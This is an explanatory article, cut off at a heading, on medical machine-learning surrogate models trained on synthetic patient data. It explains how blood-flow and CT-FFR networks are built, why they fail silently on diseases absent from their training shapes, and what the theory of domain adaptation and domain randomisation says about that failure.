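# Medical machine-learning models trained on synthetic data: where they fail, and what clinical validation should require

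## Medical models trained on simulated patients, and why they are used

A medical machine-learning model is a program that learns from examples to estimate something a doctor wants to know, such as whether a spot on an X-ray is a tumour. Most learn from records of real patients, but some learn partly or wholly from synthetic data, which are artificial cases generated by a simulator or another program. Models of blood flow rely especially heavily on synthetic data.

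A surrogate model of blood flow is a neural network that estimates the pressure and speed of the blood in an artery from the artery's shape. Doctors want those numbers because they help to decide who needs an operation, but an ordinary scan shows the shape of a vessel and not the pressure in it. The pressure can be measured by putting an instrument into the artery, or computed with computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which numerically solves the equations of fluid flow for a given vessel shape. CFD is slow and takes a specialist to set up. A surrogate model reproduces the simulator's answers in a fraction of the time, but it needs hundreds or thousands of solved examples to learn from. Hospitals rarely have scans of that many suitable arteries, so researchers generate artificial ones.

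### Two kinds of synthetic data

*Synthetic Data in Radiological Imaging* (Sizikova, Badal and colleagues, 2024) defines a synthetic case as one produced partly or wholly by computation, whereas an ordinary case comes from a physical machine and a human subject. The paper comes from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. *Addressing the Limitations of Medical Data in AI*, an FDA page on the agency's own research programme, gives much the same definition. The definition covers two very different ways of making data.

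One way to make synthetic scans is to train a generative model on real ones. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network generates images while a second is trained to tell them from real ones, which pushes the first to produce images that the second cannot distinguish. A diffusion model is trained by adding noise to real images in small steps and teaching a network to reverse those steps. The trained network can then start from pure noice and produce a new scan that is not of any particular patient. Both kinds of model get their information from the real scans used in training. *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS* (2025), a review of the European legal position, warns that if the source collection is unbalanced, the synthetic data will be at least as unbalanced.

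The other way starts from knowledge of anatomy and physics. A simulated mammogram, for instance, needs a digital breast with skin, fat, ducts and blood vessels, and a digital X-ray machine to image it. Blood-flow studies usually don't simulate a scanner. A program generates an anatomy, generally by varying a limited set of measurements, and the blood flow is then calculated from the equations of fluid flow. Some studies combine the two ways. *Synthetically trained convolutional neural networks for time-resolved aortic segmentation* describes simulated aortas, some healthy and some narrowed, set into the backgrounds of real MRI scans.

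In a blood-flow case, the vessel shape, the flow, or both can be synthetic. *Artificial intelligence-based surrogate modeling of hemodynamic indicators in abdominal aortic aneurysms* uses real shapes from 101 patients, but CFD supplied the flow for all of them. This is normal for surrogates. A small error therefore means that the network copies the simulator well, but doesn't show whether the simulator matches the patient.

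### The diseases and the decisions

A stenosis is a narrowing of a blood vessel. In the coronary arteries, which feed the heart muscle, the decision is whether to treat it with drugs alone, to open it with a stent (a small mesh tube) or to bypass it surgically. How tight the narrowing looks is an unreliable guide, since what matters is whether enough blood still gets past it. Cardiologists therefore measure the fractional flow reserve (FFR). They thread a pressure-sensing wire through the narrowing, bring the flow to its maximum with a drug, and divide the pressure beyond the narrowing by the pressure before it:

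$$\mathrm{FFR} = \frac{P_{\text{beyond}}}{P_{\text{before}}}$$

An FFR of 0.80 means that the narrowing reduces the pressure by a fifth, and a value of 0.80 or less is usually considered significant. CT-FFR estimates the same ratio from a CT scan, without the wire. One program that produces this estimate, the Siemens research software cFFR, contains a network trained on simulated coronary trees. The wire measurement serves as the reference standard, the value treated as correct when the model is scored. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. Surgeons also want flow figures, and *Prediction of 3D Cardiovascular hemodynamics before and after coronary artery bypass surgery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a network built to supply them for both stages.

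An aneurysm is a local bulge in a weakened blood vessel that can tear or burst. Surgeons try to repair it before then, and they decide when to operate mainly by its largest diameter. For the ascending aorta, the first stretch of the body's main artery, *Statistical Shape Analysis of Ascending Thoracic Aortic Aneurysm* puts the risk of fatal complications as high as 50% if an aneurysm wider than 50 mm goes untreated. Because diameter alone can't fully describe an aneurysm, much of the modelling work aims to add pressure and wall stress.

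A coarctation is a congenital narrowing of the aorta. The pressure drop across the narrowing is a major factor in deciding whether and when to widen the aorta, by surgery or with a stent. Doctors keep checking after the repair because the narrowing can come back.

### Building a blood-flow surrogate

*Synthetic Dataset Generation, Physical Consistency and Active Learning for Shape-Informed Surrogate Modeling* (Romor, Schussnig and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole procedure for the aorta, from generating artificial shapes to training networks, and reports the numbers at each stage.

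Whoever builds a set of simulated patients first has to decide what can vary between them. Romor and colleagues took their shapes from *SynthAorta* (Bošnjak, Melito and colleagues, 2024), a collection built from a single patient's aorta. Bošnjak and colleagues reduced that aorta to its centreline, a chain of points with a radius at each, and chose seven quantities to vary: the radii of the ascending aorta, the arch and the descending aorta, the curvature of the arch, an adjustment to the slope of the descending part, and two numbers for how far the vessel bends out of a flat plane. They took most of the ranges from published measurements of healthy people. To make each aorta, they set values for these seven quantities, varied the branches to the head and arms slightly, and fitted a smooth surface around the centreline.

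The common alternative is a statistical shape model, which *Deep learning-based surrogate model for 3-D patient-specific computational fluid dynamics* (2022) uses. It needs a group of real aortas. A program lines them up, averages them, and extracts the main patterns in which they differ from the average. Every new shape $s$ is then the average $\bar{s}$ plus some amount $b_k$ of each pattern $\phi_k$:

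$$s = \bar{s} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k\,\phi_k$$

SynthAorta uses Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each quantity into slices and samples from every slice. Sampling quantities independently can combine values that never occur together in one body. To avoid this, Anagnostopoulos, Rovas and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Surrogate Modeling for Personalized Blood Flow Prediction and Hemodynamic Analysis*, drew most of their 2,000 virtual patients from a population study, so that vessel size, blood pressure and the heart's output were related as they are in real people. The population study had admitted only people aged 35 to 55 without apparent cardiovascular disease.

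A shape does not yet determine a flow. The simulator also needs to know how much blood enters and what resists it on the way out. Romor and colleagues used the heartbeat of one patient for all their aortas and scaled the inflow $Q_0$ with the cube of the inlet radius $r_0$, which means that an aorta with a 10% wider inlet receives about a third more blood. At each of the four outlets they replaced the rest of the circulation with a small equation,

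$$R\,C\,\frac{dp}{dt} + p = R\,Q + p_d ,$$

in which $p$ is the pressure at the outlet, $Q$ the flow through it, $R$ the resistance of the vessels downstream, $C$ their elastic capacity to store blood, and $p_d$ a fixed background pressure of 75 mmHg. They tuned these values on the first aorta until it reached about 130 mmHg at the peak of the beat and 80 at its lowest, then rescaled them for the others. The walls stay rigid. So the virtual patients differ a good deal in their anatomy and hardly at all in pulse or blood pressure.

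Then the computer solves the Navier–Stokes equations for the blood's velocity $u$ and pressure $p$ (here divided by the blood's density):

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + u\cdot\nabla u - 2\nabla\cdot(\nu\,\nabla^{S} u) + \nabla p = 0, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0 .$$

The first equation is Newton's law of motion for a parcel of blood, with $\nu$ for its viscosity and $\nabla^{S}u$ for the rate at which the flow deforms it. The second is the condition that no blood appears or vanishes as it flows. From each simulated heartbeat of 0.78 seconds, Romor and colleagues kept only the moment of greatest inflow. They discarded simulations that crashed or became unstable, and every aorta that lost more than 5 mmHg of pressure at that moment, which they judged unlikely to be physiological. A tight narrowing also causes a pressure loss. This left 4,660 of the 5,000 aortas, of which they set aside 100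 for testing.

For each aorta, the velocity network receives the positions of about 16,000 points, their place relative to the centreline, and the velocities at the vessel's boundary, and predicts the flow in the rest of the vessel. Two more networks use that flow to predict pressure and wall shear stress, the drag of the blood along the vessel wall. Training adjusts each network's weights until its output $\hat{u}$ is close to the CFD answer $u$, usually measured by the relative error $\lVert\hat{u}-u\rVert / \lVert u\rVert$. The velocity network took 25 or 38 hours to train on one graphics processor, depending on the design. On the 100 test aortas, the average error was about 2.5% for velocity and 2% for pressure.

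To use such a network, someone traces the patient's vessel on a CT or MRI scan and converts the tracing into the form the network expects. For many designs, this means fitting it to the same template as the training shapes. *Accelerated simulation methodologies for computational vascular flow modelling* gives a prediction time of about one second for one aortic network, compared with roughly 15 minutes for a CFD run.

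### Why real data is scarce

Measurements inside an artery carry some risk, so doctors make them only when they expect the result to matter. Few patients have them, and those who do are not representative, because patients who are clearly healthy or clearly have severe disease don't need the measurement. Other requirements reduce the number further. One study that tested a blood-flow model started with 52,600 scanned patients and ended with 180.

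Some diseases are uncommon. *Statistical Shape Analysis of Ascending Thoracic Aortic Aneurysm* puts the incidence of these aneurysms at about 5 per 100,000 people a year, or about 50 new patients a year in a city of a million, spread over several hospitals and makes of scanner. Studies in this field can be very small. *Rapid prediction of wall shear stress in stenosed coronary arteries* used data from 50 patients and reported that there was no public collection of arterial flow solutions to supplement them. *Rapid wall shear stress prediction for aortic aneurysms using deep learning* used data from 23 patients, and its researchers drew ten variants of each aorta by hand.

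A scan must be labelled before it can be used to train a model. Tahir, Mutlu and colleagues (2023), in *Latest Developments in Adapting Deep Learning for Assessing TAVR Procedures and Outcomes*, a review of models for planning heart-valve replacement, call tracing heart structures tedious and add that two experts, or one expert on two days, trace the same scan differently. The next step is computational fluid dynamics (CFD). Pajaziti, Montalt-Tordera and colleagues (2023), in *Shape-driven deep neural networks for fast acquisition of aortic 3D pressure*, say hospitals do not use it routinely because it requires heavy computing, long processing and specialists. Even a simplified simulator that treats arteries as one-dimensional pipes would need more than 50 days on a single processor core for the 27,000 runs behind one of the charts by Anagnostopoulos and colleagues. Each synthetic aorta still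 needs its own run, but shapes from one template can go through the simulator automatically, while a real vessel tends to need an engineer's attention.

Privacy law limits what hospitals may share. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, data counts as anonymous only if nobody could reasonably trace it back to a person, and patients who agreed to a scan have often not agreed to every use a developer might make of it. The European Health Data Space, the EU's scheme for sharing health records across borders, should ease access, and *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS* treats synthetic images as a promising way to make better use of the scheme. Synthetic images can still compromise privacy, because a generative network can reproduce traits of its training scans closely enough for an attacker to find out whether a certain person was among them. Patients with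 rare diseases are the most exposed. A simulated aorta built from published averages carries little of this risk.

### What 729 aortas from 25 scans add

Tahir and colleagues describe a case that shows the value of generating many synthetic patients from a few real ones. Liang and colleagues used CT scans of 25 people with aneurysms of the ascending aorta to build a statistical shape model, from which they drew 729 synthetic aortas, about 29 for every real one. The computational fluid dynamics (CFD) simulations took 15 minutes each, or roughly a week of computing in total. The network trained on these simulations had average errors of 2.0% for velocity and 1.4% for pressure.

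A network of any size will memorise 25 examples, including their accidental features. The 704 extra shapes, drawn between and around those 25, give it many more combinations of width, length and curvature to learn from, each with its own solved flow. The separate flow solutions matter because a small change in shape can change the flow a great deal. Romor and colleagues tested how well a basis computed from part of their own collection could reconstruct aortas held back from it. For the shapes, the average error hardly changed between 512 and 4,096 examples, so 512 were nearly enough to describe the anatomy. For the velocities, the error levelled off only somewhere between 2,048 and 4,096, so the additional shapes were useful mainly for their flow solutions.

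Drawing more synthetic aortas cannot add anatomy that the source scans lacked. The formula builds each new shape by adding up patterns found among the 25 scanned aortas, which can differ from their average in at most 24 independent ways. All 25 patients had the same disease, so nothing in their scans would lead the formula to produce a coarctation, and it can produce a normal aorta only to the extent that one falls within the variation among diseased ones. These 25 patients therefore determined the data set's coverage, which is the range of anatomies and diseases it contains. A case unlike anything in the training data is called out-of-distribution, and for this network that includes a great many ordinary people. The statistical sample size also remains 25 patients, so an error averaged over 729 synthetic aortas is not evidence from 729 people.

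For this reason, knowing which people a data set was built from is more informative than knowing its ratio of synthetic to real cases. Pajaziti and colleagues made 3,000 synthetic aortas from 67 real ones. *Deep learning based assessment of hemodynamics in the coarctation of the aorta* draws on 228 real cases: 106 untreated coarctation patients, 37 treated coarctation patients and 85 healthy subjects. That is a larger base than 67 or 25 cases, and it covers more of the variation that matters for coarctation. Good source cases are scarce everywhere. Yalic, in *Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, a white paper from an industry working group, lists limited access to representative seed data among the remaining gaps.

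### The case for synthetic data

Without synthetic data, many of these diseases would have no model, or only one trained on a few dozen patients. It would be wrong to take catheter measurements in the aortas of 5,000 people just to build a training set, and nobody is going to do it.

Synthetic data also has virtues that real data could not match at any size. Its labels are exact in a sense that no clinic can achieve. A pressure wire gives a reading where its tip lies, while a simulation gives pressure and velocity at every point of the vessel, and the position of a simulated tumour is known to the pixel because a program put it there. No two experts can disagree about it. (The label is exact for the simulated case, of course, and only as good as the simulation for a living one.)

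Simulation also gives researchers control over what varies between patients. They can narrow one artery by 30%, 50% and 70% while everything else stays the same, a comparison that real patients don't provide. They can also include rare diseases and under-represented groups as often as they like. Sizikova and colleagues show one digital breast, with one tumour of 5 mm radius, imaged at five radiation doses. Simulating these images avoids exposing a volunteer to radiation five times for no medical benefit. Developers can use the same images to train their own models and to test other companies' models.

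The strongest argument for training on simulated patients is that the equations of blood flow hold in diseased arteries as well as healthy ones. A simulator can therefore compute the flow through a stenosis more severe than any in a hospital's archive, while a network trained on that archive has no such case to learn from. Generative models lack this advantage because their output cannot contain more information than the scans they were trained on.

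Simulation could widen the range of arteries a network can handle, but the network learns only from those somebody chose to simulate. Even within its own range, the network of Romor and colleagues was uneven. Its worst velocity errors were about 20% and its worst pressure error about 100%, and the velocity errors were largest in aortas whose descending part narrowed. These aortas were variations on a healthy one, whereas a hospital has diseased ones and an intended use, meaning particular patients, particular images and a particular decision. Before the network influences treatment, the hospital can ask for external validation, a test of the finished model on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data, but someone must first know which patients to include and which failures to look for.

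## Why a model fails on a disease its training shapes left out

The failures to look for depend on where a new vessel lies relative to the training cases. If it lies among them, the network interpolates between solved examples on every side, and a smooth curve through those examples usually passes close to the truth. If it lies outside the training range, the network has to extrapolate from its fit to other vessels, with no examples in that region to constrain the answer.

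### Past the edge of the data

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Exactness at Inference* by fitting three small networks to $x^2$ for values of $x$ between −3 and 3, then checking their output up to 6. All three matched the function almost exactly inside the training range, but outside it, the shape of each curve depended on the type of unit in the network. ReLU units are flat up to a threshold and rise in a straight line after it, so a ReLU network can only produce a chain of straight segments, and the last segment continues past the final training example. The ReLU network gave about 27 at $x = 6$ instead of 36. Sigmoid units level off at both ends, and the sigmoid network flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The network of GELU units, which are common in today's large networks, stayed closest to the true curve up to 6, but at 200 such a network returned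 about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

Adding examples inside the training range doesn't fix a network's errors outside it. When Rocha and colleagues raised the number of examples from 5 to 150, a twelve-unit network's error within the range fell about eightfold because the network could place its bends better. It still had no examples beyond the range for placing bends there.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the output of a simple class of ReLU networks becomes linear in any direction away from the origin. In their experiments, this happened just outside the range of the training data. They also found that accurate extrapolation requires a linear true relationship and training data that varies in every direction. Holding a single input constant was enough to make extrapolation fail, so training sets in which every virtual patient has the same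 pulse deserve caution. Pressure changes in a strongly nonlinear way as an artery narrows, so it doesn't meet the first condition.

### What a narrowing does to the pressure

Blood loses pressure through friction as it moves along a vessel. Suppose the radius halves and the flow stays the same. The blood now has a quarter of the area to pass through, so it moves four times as fast. It also has half the distance in which to slow from full speed in the middle to a standstill at the wall, which makes the drag on each patch of wall eight times as great. The vessel has half as much wall as before, but only a quarter of the cross-section for the pressure to push on, and that doubles the pressure needed once more. The loss is 16 times as great. For a tube of radius $r$ and length $l$, carrying a flow $Q$ of viscosity $\mu$, the general formula is

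$$\Delta P_{\text{friction}} = \frac{8\,\mu\, l\, Q}{\pi r^4}.$$

Narrowings of 20%, 50% and 70% in diameter therefore multiply the friction loss per unit length by about 2.4, 16 and 123.

A second loss occurs behind the narrowing. Blood leaves the throat as a jet, and the jet cannot widen as quickly as the vessel does. It comes away from the wall, eddies fill the space around it, and much of its extra energy of motion turns into heat instead of back into pressure. The amount depends on the square of the difference between the speed in the throat and the speed in the normal vessel. Because the same flow passes through both, the throat speed is the normal speed multiplied by $A_0/A_s$, the normal area divided by the narrowed one. This gives

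$$\Delta P_{\text{jet}} = K_t\,\frac{\rho}{2}\left(\frac{Q}{A_0}\right)^{2}\left(\frac{A_0}{A_s}-1\right)^{2},$$

where $\rho$ is the density of blood. Fossan, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning augmented reduced-order models for FFR-prediction*, use both terms for coronary arteries, with an empirical value of 1.52 for $K_t$.

Their patients also provide realistic sizes. About a quarter of the narrowed segments had a normal radius above 1.5 mm, a quarter were longer than 5 mm, and a quarter of the flows exceeded 1.5 ml per second. With those three values, and the usual viscosity and density of blood (0.0035 Pa·s and 1,050 kg/m³), the formulas give these losses in mmHg:

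| Narrowing in diameter | Friction | Jet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 70% | 12 | 28 | 40 |

(The calculation treats the whole 5 mm as equally narrow, which overstates the friction somewhat.)

Suppose the training set contains only healthy vessels, with irregularities of up to 20%. Every pressure loss in it then lies between 0.10 and 0.33 mmHg. For a 70% narrowing, a network that continues its last slope in a straight line predicts a loss of 1.5 mmHg, and a parabola through the healthy values predicts 2.6 mmHg. The true loss is 40 mmHg. If the blood enters the artery at 90 mmHg, the straight line gives an FFR of 0.98, which is a healthy reading. The formulas give 0.56, far below the 0.80 at which doctors consider a stent.

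Assuming equal flow exaggerates the gap, because a tight narrowing also reduces flow. If the vessels downstream keep the same resistance and drain into veins at 5 mmHg, flow falls to 73% of normal and the pressure loss falls to about 23 mmHg. The FFR is then 0.74, which is still on the other side of the threshold from the network's answer.

The table also shows why taking more care with healthy vessels would not help. Friction accounts for three quarters of the loss at 20% narrowing, but at 70% the jet accounts for more than two thirds. The jet has so little effect in healthy arteries that a network fitted to them has almost no data from which to learn it.

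Even data from patients with coronary disease include few tight narrowings. In the largest training set of Fossan and colleagues, half of the pressure losses across narrowed segments were below 0.35 mmHg and 90% were below about 3.2 mmHg. Networks that learned from geometry and flow alone made larger errors than networks that also received the formula's estimate. Most of that difference disappeared when they left out the 10% of cases with the highest losses, so the networks without the estimate had done worst where they had the fewest training examples.

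### What an aneurysm does to the flow

An aneurysm takes the network outside its training range in the other direction. If a vessel doubles in diameter and the flow stays the same, the average speed drops to a quarter and, if the flow is orderly, the drag on the wall drops to an eighth. A straight-line continuation of the speed trend at normal diameter reaches zero at one and a half times that diameter and predicts backward flow beyond that. A network that levels off would instead return a speed typical of a healthy vessel, which is believable but several times too high.

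A bulge or narrowing in a vessel changes the pattern of blood flow as well as its speed. In a smooth healthy vessel at the peak of the heartbeat, nearly all the blood moves forward. In a bulge, or aneurysm, the main stream tends to continue across the middle while the blood beside it turns in slow eddies, and blood close to the wall can flow backwards. Doctors care about these regions because clots form in slow blood and the wall there is already weak. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Surrogate Modeling for Fluid Flows Based on Physics-Constrained Deep Learning*, computed the flow through idealised aneurysms and found that the speed at the centre fell markedly, most of all in the largest. A narrowing also produces eddies, on its downstream side. Zou, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Residual U-Net for accurate and efficient prediction of hemodynamics*, attribute the changes in flow through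 their simulated narrowings mainly to the flow separating from the wall and the backflow that follows. Rescaling a forward flow cannot produce an eddy, so a network whose training vessels had none must get the layout of the flow wrong, even where its average speed is right.

### Why the failure is silent

When a conventional simulation goes wrong, there are often visible signs, such as the crashes in some of the runs by Romor and colleagues. A trained network does the same multiplications for every vessel and always finishes. Preparing the scan gives no warning either. Romor and colleagues tested their network on real aortas with coarctation, which their own analysis placed outside the training range. They first fitted each aorta to the template of the training shapes. After that step, a diseased aorta has the same format as any other, and the network returns a complete flow field for it.

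An FFR of 0.98 looks the same whether it comes from a healthy artery or from a bad extrapolation. The doctor who receives it has no wire measurement to compare it with, because the model was used to avoid taking one. Rocha and colleagues discuss earlier findings that the outputs of many networks with large inputs, such as images, drift towards a constant as cases become less like the training data, and that this constant is close to the best single guess for the training data. They consider this in some respects more dangerous than a wild answer, because a middling value arouses less suspicion. If a network was trained on healthy vessels, the middling value is a healthy one, so the error tends to hide disease.

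A common safeguard is to train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. In an artificial test by Rocha and colleagues, such groups gave wrong answers with high confidence on cases far from the training data, so agreement is weak evidence that a prediction is right. The usual test score is no better as a warning. Romor and colleagues drew their test aortas from the same generator as their training aortas, so the low average errors measure only how well the model interpolates.

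### A bound on the error

Learning theory has a formal statement of the problem. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a model trained on cases from one population, the source, and used on another, the target. Here the source is the simulated vessels and the target is the hospital's patients. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether the FFR is 0.80 or less, they proved that

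$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda .$$

The model's error on patients, $\varepsilon_T(h)$, is at most its error on simulated cases, $\varepsilon_S(h)$, plus half the distance between the two populations, plus $\lambda$, the lowest combined error on both populations that any single model in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve. $\mathcal{H}$ is the family of models from which training picks. Any two models in the family disagree on some fraction of simulated cases and some fraction of patients. The distance is twice the largest difference between these fractions for any pair, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

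The proof compares the trained model with the best joint model, the one with the lowest combined error on simulated cases and patients. On simulated cases, the two models disagree at most as often as the sum of their error rates. Their disagreement rate on patients can be higher by at most half the distance between the simulated and patient data. The trained model's error rate on patients is at most that disagreement rate plus the joint model's error rate on patients.

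The distance is useful because a hospital can estimate it from scans alone, without measuring any pressures, by training a classifier to tell simulated shapes from real ones. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes $\lambda$ as a term that cannot be estimated and that reflects how hard the transfer was to begin with. Calculating it would require correct answers for the target patients, which a hospital lacks for a disease nobody simulated.

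The bound can be true and still give no protection. Suppose the source contains only healthy aortas and the target only coarctations, and the family contains two models that agree on every healthy aorta and disagree on every coarctation. The distance is then 2, half of it is 1, and the bound allows an error rate above 100%.

A low error bound can be falsely reassuring when the missing disease is rare. Suppose 2% of a hospital's patients have the disease and the rest resemble the simulated cases. The distance between the simulated and real patient distributions cannot exceed 0.04, so it adds at most 2 percentage points to the bound. If the model errs on 2% of simulated cases and $\lambda$ is close to zero, the bound is about 4%. The model could be wrong about every patient with the disease and still stay within that bound.

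### Why a generative model cannot supply the missing disease

A generative model trained only on healthy scans can't be relied on to draw diseased vessels. Suppose healthy aortas look the same in two worlds, but coarctations are a sharp local pinch in one and a long taper in the other. The training data is the same in both worlds, so the model is too. If it draws any coarctations at all, they are wrong in at least one world, and nothing in its training determines which. It might draw a realistic one by luck, but nobody could tell that it was realistic without scans of the disease.

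Exaggerating the patterns of a statistical shape model has the same problem. Patterns taken from healthy aortas usually spread their changes along the vessel, so a large coefficient tends to produce an aorta that is thin along its length, while the disease would narrow it at one point.

Simpler ways of multiplying cases have the same limit. *Rapid prediction of wall shear stress in stenosed coronary arteries* describes making 550 synthetic vessels from 50 real ones by reversing the flow, changing its speed, or both. These changes don't alter how tight a narrowing is, so the synthetic vessels kept the narrowings of the real ones, which averaged 47.0% with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. The patients came from a study that required an FFR of 0.81 to 0.85, just above the usual threshold for treatment. The network's average error was 6% on held-out patients from this group, but that doesn't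 show how accurate it would be on a 70% narrowing.

### Does the same physics carry over?

A surrogate network trained on blood-flow simulations may not extrapolate to diseased arteries, even though the flow equations hold there too. The simulator solves those equations anew for each vessel, while the network only fits solutions for the vessels in its training data.

The argument has some force if a developer builds the right physics into the network. Friction loss becomes a straight line when the network works with the logarithms of radius and pressure, and a ReLU network can continue a straight line correctly. Xu and colleagues concluded that successful extrapolation depends on somebody encoding the nonlinear part of the problem in the inputs or the design. But the encoding has to suit the problem, and the jet loss does not lie on the same line as the friction loss. Continuing the logarithmic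 trend from a 20% narrowing to 70% in the worked example gives a loss of 102 mmHg, more than the pressure at which the blood entered the artery.

Sun and colleagues went further and trained a network without any simulated solutions, instead penalising it wherever its output violated the Navier–Stokes equations. They used idealised vessels ranging from a straight tube to one narrowed by about 80%. This let them include severe disease without running simulations for training. However, the penalty still applied only to the range they had chosen, and even within that range the network slightly underestimated the speed in the tightest narrowing they show, which was about 56%. Zou and colleagues also chose a range, 15% to 55% for one-sided narrowings, and demonstrated that their network could handle new flow conditions only between those used in training. They still recommend full simulation for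 novel or complex cases.

Theory also gives reason to doubt that shared physics is enough. The formal version of "the physics is the same" is an assumption called covariate shift, which holds when the training data and target data contain different cases but one rule gives the correct answer in both. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, give a simple example in which points lie along a line, alternately labelled 0 and 1. The training data contain only the 0s and the target data only the 1s. One rule labels all the points correctly, and the two sets can be arbitrarily close together, but a model that divides the line at a single point and fits the training data perfectly gets nearly every target point wrong. The example shows that a shared rule does not guarantee accuracy on the target data. It does not show that a blood-flow surrogate must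 fail, because blood flow varies much more smoothly than alternating labels. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) similarly found that, without strong prior knowledge about the task, a guarantee would require a prohibitively large number of training cases.

### Can enough variety make reality one more variation?

Domain randomisation, a method from robotics, is a more practical reply. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) proposed that if simulated scenes vary enough, a network will treat real scenes as further variations. They trained networks only on computer-generated images to locate an object on a table. Colours, lighting, camera position and clutter changed at random from image to image, often unrealistically. On 480 real webcam pictures, the networks were off by about 1.5 cm on average, compared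 with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation.

Tobin and colleagues got a striking result, but they varied how the scene looked while keeping the target object's size and shape fixed. Each network learned to find one of eight known solids. The medical counterpart would be variation in noise, contrast or scanner, where the method makes good sense, but a stenosis changes the shape of the anatomy itself.

*Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) puts the underlying assumption in symbols. If $\phi$ stands for everything that can differ between environments, the method presupposes that

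$$P_{\text{DR}}(\phi_{\text{real}}) > 0,$$

meaning that the random generator has some chance of producing the real world. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, make a stronger assumption, that the real environment is one of the simulated ones. On that basis they proved that a robot's control program can transfer without any real training data. Their result also relies on memory. The robot acts many times, works out from the consequences which environment it is in, and adjusts. A blood-flow surrogate gets one scan and gives one answer, so it has no chance to find out that it is dealing with an unfamiliar disease.

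Being close to reality isn't always sufficient either. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to the real environment, yet the control program that does best across them still breaks a safety limit in reality. More recent surveys credit the method with successes, including a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube, but also describe its drawbacks. Training for every possibility makes a system conservative. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), this is worthwhile when the target is unknown and failure would be serious, but otherwise it wastes performance. *Physical AI* (2026) cautions that wide ranges are not enough by themselves. It cites a study in which adding simulated data to scarce real data raised success rates two- to sevenfold, but the gains levelled off unless the amount of real data also grew.

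For arteries, the method works if the generator can produce the disease. If the training set includes narrowings from 0% to 90%, a 70% narrowing requires only interpolation, and experiments that add disease to the training data rely on this. Widening the generator's existing parameter ranges often does not add the missing disease. For instance, the aorta generator that Romor and colleagues used has a single radius for each main stretch of the vessel. Changing these radii makes the aorta larger, smaller or more tapered, but no setting narrows it over only a few millimetres, as a coarctation does, so the generator cannot produce one however wide the ranges are.

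## Examining the training data: which diseases it contains and how its answers were computed

The gap in that aorta generator is visible in its list of settings, before anyone trains a network or scans a patient. A hospital considering a model can therefore start by comparing the developer's description of the training cases with the diseases its own patients have. It also needs a description of the simulator that computed the answers, because a network that accurately reproduces a wrong simulator's results will be wrong too. The Siemens cFFR model is a good example because its developers described both.

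### How Siemens built the cFFR model

Lucian Itu and colleagues at Siemens published the method in 2016. They generated 12,000 synthetic coronary trees, computed the FFR throughout each one with a simplified flow simulation, trained a network on 10,000 of them and kept 2,000 for checking, according to *Diagnostic accuracy of coronary computed tomography angiography-derived fractional flow reserve (CT-FFR)*. They did not use any patients' pressure readings in training.

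Itu, Passerini and colleagues (2016), in *Synthetic data-driven hemodynamic determination in medical imaging*, a Siemens patent, describe how a program can draw such a tree. It picks a radius for the first artery at random, then a length and a rate of taper. A random yes or no decides whether each side branch exists, and another decides whether a segment has a narrowing. The program then moves on to the next branches until it has drawn the whole tree. At each fork, the radius of the parent artery $r_p$ and those of its two daughters obey a power law,

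$$r_p^{\,\xi} = r_{1}^{\,\xi} + r_{2}^{\,\xi},$$

with an exponent $\xi$ between 2 and 3. The choice matters more than it may seem. If an artery of 2 mm radius divides equally, its daughters have a radius of 1.59 mm with an exponent of 3 and 1.41 mm with an exponent of 2. Because friction depends on the fourth power of the radius, the narrower daughters lose about 59% more pressure per millimetre at the same flow.

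For the cFFR model, the developers allowed up to three narrowings on a main branch and up to two on a side branch. They varied each narrowing's severity, length and centre position, the length of its tightest stretch, and how the vessel tapered along it. They also placed narrowings at forks, but left out aneurysms and rare coronary anomalies.

For each point along an artery, the network receives 28 numbers that describe the vessel's shape at that point, upstream of it and downstream of it, rather than the tree itself. It has four hidden layers of 256, 64, 16 and 4 units and a single output unit that gives the FFR. It has about 25,000 adjustable weights, which is small for a neural network. The hidden units are sigmoid units and the output is a weighted sum of the last four, so the output always stays within a fixed interval. An unfamiliar disease is therefore unlikely to produce an absurd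 number that would alert a doctor.

The patent also proposes inputs that carry some physics. One is a score for each narrowing,

$$s = f_4(r)\,w + f_5(r)\,w^2,$$

in which $f_4$ and $f_5$ depend on the vessel's radius $r$ along the narrowing, and $w$ is a weight estimated from the healthy radius. If $w$ stands for the flow, this has the same form as the friction and jet losses in the previous section. Another proposal deserves a question to the vendor. When a scan lacks one of the inputs, the patent allows the software to estimate it from similar trees in the synthetic database, and the training set's assumptions then become part of the patient's data.

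The network took 2.4 seconds per patient on a workstation, compared with 196 seconds for the simulator. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Fractional Flow Reserve Assessment*, a 2026 review, calls the synthetic database a key innovation because it exposed the network to a broader range of disease. *Incremental diagnostic value of coronary computed tomography angiography derived fractional flow reserve* describes version 3.5.2 of the software, which Siemens still did not sell commercially, as trained on 12,000 synthetic coronary models. Because the database has remained in use, any gaps in it may still matter.

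### Drawing up a coverage table

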